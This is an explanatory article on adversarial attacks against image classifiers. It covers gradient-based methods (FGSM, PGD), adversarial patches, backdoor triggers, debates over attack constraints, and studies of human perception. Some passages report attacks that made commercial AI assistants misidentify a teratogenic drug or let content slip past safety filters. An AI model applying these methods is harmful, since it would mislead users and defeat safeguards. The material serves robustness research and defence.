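# Adversarial patches, the limits on how visible an attack may be, and backdoor triggers

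## Adversarial examples and how attacks on image classifiers are built

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the classifier make a mistake. The attacker may spread a faint change over the whole picture, put a conspicuous pattern in one part of it, or tamper with the training so that a chosen mark later changes the label. Many definitions add a condition about appearance. For example, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires that the input still resemble a valid one to a person. Researchers disagree about whether the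 definition should include that condition, but most of the standard tools were developed under it.

### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 255, though many papers divide by 255 so that the range is 0 to 1.

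The network turns these numbers into one score per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls these scores logits. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. If the logits for panda, gibbon and washing machine are 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the label is "panda". A classifier for ImageNet, a large and widely used collection of labelled photographs, does this for 1,000 classes.

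The loss is a single number for how wrong the output is. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 0.14 at a probability of 0.867 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. During training, the developer repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The developer then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

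An attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient in one pass. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value raises the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it does. For a 224 × 224 RGB image, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each color value of each pixel.

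### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked for the smallest change r that would give a picture x a label l of their choosing:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with x + r still a valid image

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and every picture they tried. One figure shows a column of altered photographs, all labelled "ostrich" by AlexNet, a leading network of the time.

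Random noise is much less effective at fooling a classifier than changes designed for that purpose. In a test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Designed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

The weakness was also not limited to one network. Two networks were each trained on a different half of the 60,000 training digits. Digits altered to fool one network raised the other's error only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Scaling the same changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error to 43%, while random noise of that size still gave an error of only 2.7%.

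### One step, then many

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ J is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1, so every value in the picture moves up or down by exactly ε. This is the norm bound, which limits how much the attacker may change each value. In the best-known demonstration, a step of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record, made the network GoogLeNet classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

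Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by considering a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. With n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5, far more than the gap of 2 between panda and gibbon above. If the signs of the changes were random instead, their effects would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.03.

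The sum is exact only for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this with tests in which the network's output was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The arithmetic still shows why tiny changes to many values are dangerous, but it is not a settled explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable.

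If the slopes change along the way, it makes sense to measure them more than once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps of size α:

x₀ = x, and then xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

Clip moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. In the experiments, α was 1 and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε.

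Take one pixel whose red value is 120, with ε = 4, which gives five steps.

- **FGSM.** Suppose the slope at this pixel is +0.03. The value goes to 124. A slope of +0.0001 would also have sent it to 124, and a slope of −0.03 to 116.
- **Iterated FGSM.** The value climbs to 121, 122 and 123. By then all the other values have moved too, and suppose that the slope here has turned negative. The last two steps bring the value back to 122 and then 121. Had the slope stayed positive, the fifth step would have reached 125, and clipping would have returned it to 124.

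Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under constraints. They started it from a random point within the permitted range. Later papers mostly use the name PGD.

### Measuring the size of a change

The change itself, r = x′ − x, is the perturbation. Attack papers mostly measure it with one of three norms:

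- L0 is the number of entries that differ: ‖r‖₀ = the count of i with rᵢ ≠ 0. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels has changed.
- L2 is the straight-line length: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change: ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|.

L0, L2 and L∞ can rank the same two changes to an image differently. Brightening one black pixel by 224 levels in a 224 × 224 greyscale image gives an L0 of 1 and an L2 and L∞ of 224. Brightening every pixel by one level gives an L0 of 50,176 and an L∞ of 1, but the L2 is still 224. The first change produces a bright dot, while the second isn't visible. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. FGSM and related attacks cap L∞, so under a budget of "8/255" every pixel value can change by up to eight levels.

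### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack only needs to produce a wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues noted that on ImageNet the resulting mistakes can be uninteresting, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted attack must produce a chosen label t, so the attacker changes the image in steps that lower the loss for t rather than raise the loss for the true class. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network rated least likely, which can make the network label a dog as an aeroplane.

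Most attacks make a new perturbation for each picture, but a universal perturbation works on many pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) gave the idea its name and presented one faint pattern, computed from a fairly small set of pictures, that makes a network misclassify most new pictures as well.

The attacks described so far are white-box, meaning that the attacker can see the model's parameters and so compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the parameters but may still be able to send the model pictures and see its outputs. The usual approach is to use gradients to attack a surrogate model that the attacker does have. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, from which they could obtain only labels. They sent it synthetic pictures, trained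 a surrogate on the labels it returned, built adversarial examples against the surrogate, and submitted them to the hosted model, which misclassified 84.24% of them.

An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also succeeds against another. Attacks still transfer to current systems. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on public models that match images with text, and the resulting images misled commercial assistants including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In their tests on misidentifying people and evading content filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

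Such percentages are attack success rates, the share of attacked images on which the attacker's goal is met. For an untargeted attack on N images,

success rate = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y) / N

and for a targeted attack the count covers only images that receive the label t. The rate means little without the model, the surrogate and the budget beside it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, using a network called ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and then tried the results on other networks, among them VGG-16:

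| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (white-box) | Success on VGG-16 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% |

Iteration makes the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but less effective on VGG-16. The extra steps may fit the noise to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 does not share.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and trains it on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues described this as a contest in which the developer chooses parameters to minimise the average loss, while an attacker chooses the permitted perturbation of each picture that maximises the loss on that picture.

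Training a classifier on adversarial examples partly protects it against attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which cut its error under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then found that when the attacker may make larger changes to the image, training on examples from this single-step method gives no protection against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps. They trained with PGD instead. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 45.8% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

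Robustness has improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models, and the most robust on CIFAR-10 at that budget scores 93.6% on ordinary pictures and 75.28% under attack. Its score on ordinary pictures is still 5.9 points below the best undefended model's. ImageNet is harder. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a strong defended model with 79.7% ordinary accuracy and 62.3% under attack, at only half the budget.

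Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust models classify images as people do. They generated images on which pairs of robust models disagreed and asked people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 81.3% for agreement between participants. So a model can resist small pixel changes and still draw its category boundaries where people would not. The training also covers only the perturbations that the developer allowed for. For example, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value rules out repainting part of the picture.

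### Patch, patch-wise noise and trigger

Kurakin and colleagues contrasted their own attack, which could alter every pixel but only slightly, with a face-recognition attack that used printed glasses frames and could alter only the pixels on the frames, but by any amount. An adversarial patch is like the glasses attack in that the attacker replaces a confined region of the image with an optimised pattern, without a small cap on how much each pixel changes. A patch 50 pixels square covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, so its L0 size is modest, but its L∞ size can be close to the maximum.

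A patch-wise perturbation is faint noise over the whole image, not a patch, despite its name. It has the same kind of L∞ cap as FGSM, but changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction so that the attack transfers better to unseen models.

A backdoor, or trojan, attack begins during training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) separates attacks at training time from attacks at run time, and a backdoor involves both. The attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be an arbitrary mark because the model learns to respond to it during training. A small coloured square on a stop sign could therefore be a patch or a trigger, and someone looking at a photograph of the sign could not tell which without knowing how the model was trained.

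## Must an attack go unnoticed? The argument over the rules

Researchers usually keep a perturbation small so that nobody will notice it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether any real attacker has to meet that condition. They reviewed papers on defences against small perturbations and found the same rules, which they called the standard rules, in well over fifty of them. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random picture from the data, may add a perturbation whose norm is at most ε, and wins if the classifier then gives a wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the standard rules lack a strong security motivation. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author whose fast gradient sign method works within these rules, disagreed with the others on some points.

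### Five constraints on the attacker

How much freedom an attacker has depends on who looks at the input and on whether the attacker must start from a given image. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five cases:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given image with a change that a person cannot detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given image with any change that leaves its content intact | A pirated boxing match |
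| Non-suspicious | Any input that seems real to a person | A hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained | Any input that carries the required content | A spam image |
| Unconstrained | Anything | A face shown to a stolen phone |

A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match without being caught by software that checks for copies of it. The stream must still show that match, but viewers will put up with a different crop or a wide border because they want to watch for free. Pirates already crop videos and film television screens to get past such software.

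The voice assistant is a weaker example, as Gilmer and colleagues admit. An attacker hides a command, perhaps to unlock a security system, in a television advertisement. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is in the room and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. If the assistant does confirm it, hiding the command gains the attacker little, and the case is arguably unconstrained.

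Spammers can compose an advertisement as an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Malware authors have similar freedom, because their program can take any form that still does its damage. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition has even more freedom, since nobody else sees what the thief holds up to the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that somebody would want to attack and where the change had to be undetectable, but found none. They conceded that subtlety can help, because the attacker may be able to deny the attack more easily or use it for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change may still succeed with a visible one, or with a different starting image.

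### Testing the premises on a stop sign

The case for requiring an imperceptible attack rests on four premises:

1. A person inspects the input.
2. That person would act on a visible change.
3. The person can compare the input with the original.
4. The attacker cannot choose another starting image.

An attacker has no reason to hide the attack if nobody inspects the input, or if the people who inspect it don't act on what they see. If nobody can compare the altered input with the original, it only has to look ordinary. An attacker who can choose a different picture doesn't need to stay close to the one they were given.

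Perhaps the most common example in the defence papers is a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars misread it, but this example fits none of the premises very well.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a conspicuous sticker that causes classifiers to report a toaster. They dropped the requirement that an attack go unnoticed, partly because many models run without a person validating every input. For example, many people see a stop sign, but nobody checks the camera's pictures before a self-driving car acts on them. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that an attacker may find a moment when nobody is watching, and that having a person check faces would defeat the purpose of an automated system that verifies millions of them.

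People who notice a change may also do nothing about it. Brown and colleagues gave this as their other reason, noting that someone who sees a patch may not understand its purpose and may take it for art. Road signs pick up stickers and scratches all the time, and a passer-by who reports one may do so only after a crash. But in some places an attack does have to go unnoticed. At an entrance with security guards, for example, the guards would stop someone in an obviously odd disguise.

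People can more rarely compare an altered input with the original. A driver knows what stop signs look like but has no earlier photograph of this one for comparison. The guards never see the intruder's undisguised face either. Gilmer and colleagues therefore class a good disguise as a non-suspicious input, however different it is from the face underneath.

The attacker can usually choose the starting image too, by picking another sign or another junction. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker just submits ordinary, unaltered pictures and hopes for a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 6.4% of ordinary pictures wrong, so an attacker who kept trying would need about 16 pictures on average. The best undefended model gets about 0.5% wrong, which raises the average to about 200, so the defence makes this attack easier.

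Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much such mistakes matter. For security, he argued, it also matters whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it, and use it against other models, and the fast gradient sign method produces such errors. He wanted developers to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. In one comparison he cited, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

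An attacker could also knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows some down and some junctions never had the sign they should have. A sticker that affects only machines would probably go unreported for longer than a fallen sign, which also misleads human drivers, and Gilmer and colleagues concede this advantage. But it is a reason to use a sticker that looks like ordinary vandalism, not a reason to make the change imperceptible.

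Other common examples have similar problems. A driver trying to avoid camera fines could perturb a licence plate, but people may review the photographs, and a retractable cover or fake mud would hide the plate from them as well as from the software. Someone trying to pass a face-recognition checkpoint as another person would do better with a prosthetic that also fools the guard than with glasses that fool only the software.

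### Reasons to keep the limit anyway

The fullest reply is Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences whose authors include Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry. They grant that norm-bounded attacks are "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They keep them because a claim of robustness means little until somebody says what the attacker may do. With a distance D and a limit ε, one can define robustness as an expected worst-case loss:

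E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Adversarial training tries to minimise the average loss under the worst permitted changes. Anyone who finds a more harmful permitted change shows that the reported figure was too favourable, so a claim of robustness can be falsified whether or not any criminal would attack in this way.

Researchers can't compute the exact maximum for most networks, so they run the best attack they have and hope it comes close. By 2018, later attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues worried that the field relied so heavily on a number that later work so often overturned. One could equally argue that those refutations show the test works.

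A deliberate search can also find errors that random testing misses. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, whereas an adversary who looks for one may find it. If a strong adversary can't find a failure, that is good evidence that chance events won't cause one. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson, writing online as catherio, called small perturbations a proof of concept showing that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making obvious mistakes.

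Another defence of the limit is that any robust model should at least withstand small perturbations. An attacker who is allowed to make any content-preserving change can also make an invisible one, so a model that fails against invisible changes fails against that attacker too. Carlini and colleagues say this is "almost certainly" true of more realistic attackers in general. It is less clear for attackers who work with physical objects, because a person with a sticker can't adjust every pixel a camera records.

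However, passing this minimum is very weak evidence that a classifier can withstand larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which requires no access to the model's parameters or training data. The median number of attempts before the network made a mistake was six.

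The minimum also has a price, because training for it usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when this is worth paying. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, that the robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. Leaving aside the extra cost of training, the two models then break even when

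A · p = z

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. For the CIFAR-10 models above, which differ by 5.9 points, attacks would have to make up about 6% of all inputs. The threshold falls if a successful attack does much more damage than an ordinary mistake, as when the money from a fraudulent loan disappears abroad. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models, but they still value laboratory tests for learning what models can and cannot do.

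The limit also helps keep the original label correct. If an attacker turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, the network is right to answer "8", and counting that as an error would make the test worthless. If the change is small enough, researchers can assume that the original label still applies and score thousands of altered pictures automatically. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this was a purpose of the norm limit in Goodfellow's 2014 paper, which treated small perturbations as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem. The hope was that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but Gilmer and colleagues thought this had not happened by 2018.

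It is possible to protect the label without hiding the change. Borji proposes to count any altered image x′ for which

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

where g gives the true label, as an expert would judge it. This allows rotation, blur and plainly visible changes. The difficulty is that somebody now has to determine g(x′) for every altered picture, or argue that a whole family of changes leaves it alone. A norm limit avoids that work, though only as far as small changes really do preserve what people see.

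These are good reasons to use a norm limit in the laboratory, but they don't show that attackers have to hide their changes. Carlini and colleagues themselves note that malware only has to evade detection and still do harm, so changes to it need not be small. In slides for a later talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems under realistic assumptions.

### What real attackers do

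Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They began with the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then turned to a security company whose phishing detector uses image classifiers to examine screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these and stopped after finding 100 possible adversarial examples. The methods were crude and visible. Phishers had changed the style of the impersonated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used tricks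 like these against text-recognition software for decades.

This supports the critics, with some reservations. The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would not include an attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit they can't rule out the use of gradients, because only the attacker knows how a page was made. In their 2023 slides, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

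The evidence that attackers don't hide their changes is firmer than the evidence that they don't use gradients, since anyone can see a blurred logo. But a phishing page has to deceive its victim, which makes it a non-suspicious input. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses the 100 pages alongside ones made in the laboratory, and Apruzzese, Conti and Wang describe two user studies in it with 470 participants in all. Yuan, in a dissertation that covers this research, reports that people are more likely to notice adversarial pages that contain typing errors. A phisher therefore has some reason to be careful but doesn't need to match the genuine page pixel for pixel.

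Real systems also make it hard to refine an attack by trial and error. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity as well as the content classifier. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. Knowledge of the target can matter more than computation. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, rewrote the pages' underlying code and needed only 320 queries.

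Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly repeats this picture without new observations of attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others to say that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It calls simple, blind changes the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but notes that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. A weak model can therefore be attacked even without gradients.

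*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) argues that attackers should be more cautious, because prominent noise makes an attack more likely to be detected and stopped. That is a sensible motive for stealth, but it is assumed rather than observed in attackers. Reports of "real-world" attacks need similar care. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Raff and colleagues examined cases mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They found that some came from academics who attacked real products without malice, and that in others the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

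### When the person trusts the model's answer

The strongest case for hidden changes comes from AI assistants that answer questions about pictures. Zhang and colleagues point out that users who ask an assistant about a photograph assume it sees what they see. Unlike a visible pattern, which might make them suspicious, a hidden change gives no warning. In one test, they altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to make models mistake the drug for a prenatal supplement. Five of six commercial models said in every trial that the drug was safe during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it.

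Here a person inspects the image and would probably act on an obvious change. But the user seldom has the original to compare it with, and the attacker chooses the starting picture. For the drug, Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of 32/255 per pixel value, four times their usual limit, because the printed text on packaging makes an attack harder. The test with famous photographs comes closest to the standard rules, since many viewers already know the pictures. The researchers altered eight pictures of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, to resemble the phrase "fake news". Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 100% of the answers then called the event fake. When the aim is to get forbidden content past a filter, however, people must still be able to recognise that content, so the constraint is closer to content preservation. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that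 in many other settings attackers can use stickers or unusual inputs without needing to hide them.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack with the opposite aim, to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures. The attacker posts altered images online, other people include them in their requests to an AI service, and the filter blocks those requests. The changes have to escape notice, or people would stop sharing the images. But these people have probably never seen the originals, so an altered picture that looks ordinary should circulate as well as one that looks identical to its original.

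## Do limits on pixel change match what people notice?

Researchers rarely ask people whether an attacked image looks identical to the original, or even ordinary. Most rely on a norm limit instead. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, all widely cited, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers did, and another fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

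### Two attacks on one image

Take a colour image 299 pixels on a side, the input size of a network called Inception V3. It has 89,401 pixels and therefore 268,203 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. One attacker adds noise that moves every value up or down by 16/255. Another pastes in a patch of 42 × 42 pixels, which changes each of the 5,292 values it covers by half the range. The L2 lengths of the two changes are

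noise: (16/255) × √268,203 ≈ 32.5

patch: 0.5 × √5,292 ≈ 36.4

The two attacks have similar lengths, although the patch changes only 2% of the pixels. Under other norms their sizes differ widely, and which attack is larger depends on the norm. The table includes L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Norm | Noise | Patch | Smaller attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 89,401 | 1,764 | Patch, by a factor of 51 |
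| L1 | 16,828 | 2,646 | Patch, by a factor of 6 |
| L2 | 32.5 | 36.4 | Noise, by 11% |
| L∞ | 0.063 | 0.5 | Noise, by a factor of 8 |

An L∞ limit of 16/255 allows the noise and forbids the patch. A limit of 2,000 changed pixels does the opposite. An L2 limit of 40 allows both, even though the patch is an obvious square and the noise is a faint grain over the whole image.

Norms also don't measure how the changes are arranged. Suppose the attacker raises every value by 16/255 instead of adding noise. As long as no value hits the top of its range, this change is the same size as the noise in every norm, but it looks like a slightly longer exposure.

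A sideways shift of one pixel is an even clearer case, because hardly anyone would notice it but the measured change can be large. If the image shows black and white vertical stripes, each ten pixels wide, the shift turns 30 columns from black to white or the reverse. That changes 10% of the pixels by the full range, so L∞ is at its maximum and the L2 length is 164, five times that of the noise. Photographs have softer edges and give smaller numbers, but the same thing happens wherever they contain fine detail. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, point out that L2 also fails to match human vision when an image is blurred.

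### Where people begin to notice

A norm could still be useful if people started to notice changes at roughly the same size each time. Sen and colleagues tested this with three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and ten kinds of change. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. They could reverse steps to check. The researchers kept the 42 of 68 participants who responded correctly to four control trials.

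The size at which people noticed a change varied widely with the kind of change. With each value on a scale of 0 to 255, the median L1 size of just-noticeable FGSM noise on the panda was about 1,070,000, roughly 120 times the figure of about 8,900 for dots scattered over 96 pixels. On the macaw, PGD noise became noticeable at an L2 size of 1,049, but a change that moved every value towards the middle of its range had to reach 4,402. The L∞ thresholds also varied, and on the cat people needed a change of 35 levels to notice a small rectangle but only 12 to notice a larger square.

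One comparison shows that no norm matches what people notice. Two of the changes to the cat image altered the red value of 288 pixels, one in pixels scattered at random and the other in pixels around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes are the same size in any norm, but people noticed the scattered one at a median of 62 levels and the one around the eyes at 37.

In another case, a change was harder to see when it covered more of the picture. People noticed a change to a 101 × 101 square on the panda at a median of 6 levels, but they noticed the same kind of change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made it visible. If so, any patch with a sharp border would be easier to notice. But a change confined to a small area can also be hard to see. In *IAP* (2025), 28 participants detected patches designed to be invisible only 4.2% of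 the time, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack.

Of the measures tested, the 3-norm, which is the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes, fit best. By this measure, the patch in the example above is about twice as large a change as the noise (8.7 against 4.0). But it still left a lot of variation, and three photographs are a small basis for choosing a new standard.

These viewers also had unusually good conditions for noticing the change, because they knew the original and watched the change grow. For the panda, the median threshold for seeing FGSM noise works out at about 4/255 per value, so the common budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 are about two and four times what a typical participant could just see.

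### How often viewers spot the noise

Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each, in random order, with a quarter-second blank between them, and had them answer "same" or "different". They collected about 1,000 answers for each attack at each strength. They also included pairs of identical images, which people called "different" 4.1% of the time. This false-alarm rate matters because a viewer who always answered "different" would catch every attack.

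Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been perturbed, viewing them one at a time. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked with limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the weakest attacks, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The text doesn't say how often people called clean images perturbed. This is a serious gap because four out of five images were attacked, so a participant who leaned towards answering "perturbed" would have done well.

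*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on commercial AI assistants and includes a newer test. Participants labelled 25 attacked and 25 clean images, mixed at random, and the researchers averaged the results over ten groups.

| Study | What viewers judged | L∞ limit | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
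|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Original and altered image in turn | 2/255 | 7% | 4.1% |
| | | 4/255 | 11% | 4.1% |
| | | 8/255 | 39% | 4.1% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | One image at a time | 8/255 | Over 80% | No number in the text |
| Zhao and colleagues | One image at a time | 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| | | 16/255 | 42% | 2% |

At the same limit of 8/255, people flagged from 27% to over 80% of attacked images. Differences in study design probably explain part of this range. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants a strongly attacked image beforehand, and each participant saw several versions of the same bird. The noise also differed. At a limit of 16/255, or 0.063, the attack by Zhao and colleagues changed each pixel value by only about 0.038 on average, so the limit overstates the actual change.

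Zhao and colleagues stress that people passed 58% of the attacked images as clean at 16/255, even though they were looking for perturbations. But people flagged only 2% of the clean images, and about 95% of the images they flagged had been attacked, so they could clearly see something in many of the pictures. At 8/255 they flagged fewer attacked images and more clean ones, which suggests that they were guessing more.

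Even a low false-alarm rate would be a problem for a moderator. If one image in a thousand were attacked and the moderator performed like these participants at 16/255, the moderator would raise about 48 false alarms for every attack caught.

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16/255. They showed ten people 40 attacked images, told them that exactly half were perturbed, and asked them to pick which. People picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from two versions of the researchers' own method. Because the instructions forced an average of 50%, these figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates. Even so, attacks with the same L∞ limit evidently differ a lot in visibility. L1 and L2 don't match the ranking either, since SSA-CWA's changes are slightly larger than AnyAttack's by both measures but people picked its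 images less often.

### Distances computed by neural networks

Instead of comparing pixels, one can compare how a neural network responds to them. The best-known measure of this kind is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, where "patch" just means a small piece of an image. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run both images through the same classifier and record the outputs of every layer. Each layer gives a list of numbers for each position in the image.
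2. Scale each list to length 1, and divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer so that large layers don't dominate.
3. Join all the numbers into one long list φ(x) for each image, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version also weights the numbers to fit people's judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out.

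They used this distance to define a perceptual threat model, which is meant to allow the attacker any change that a person can't see. The model approximates this by allowing any change with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, which can include small warps and changes of colour as well as noise. Adversarial patches generally fall outside this model because people can see them.

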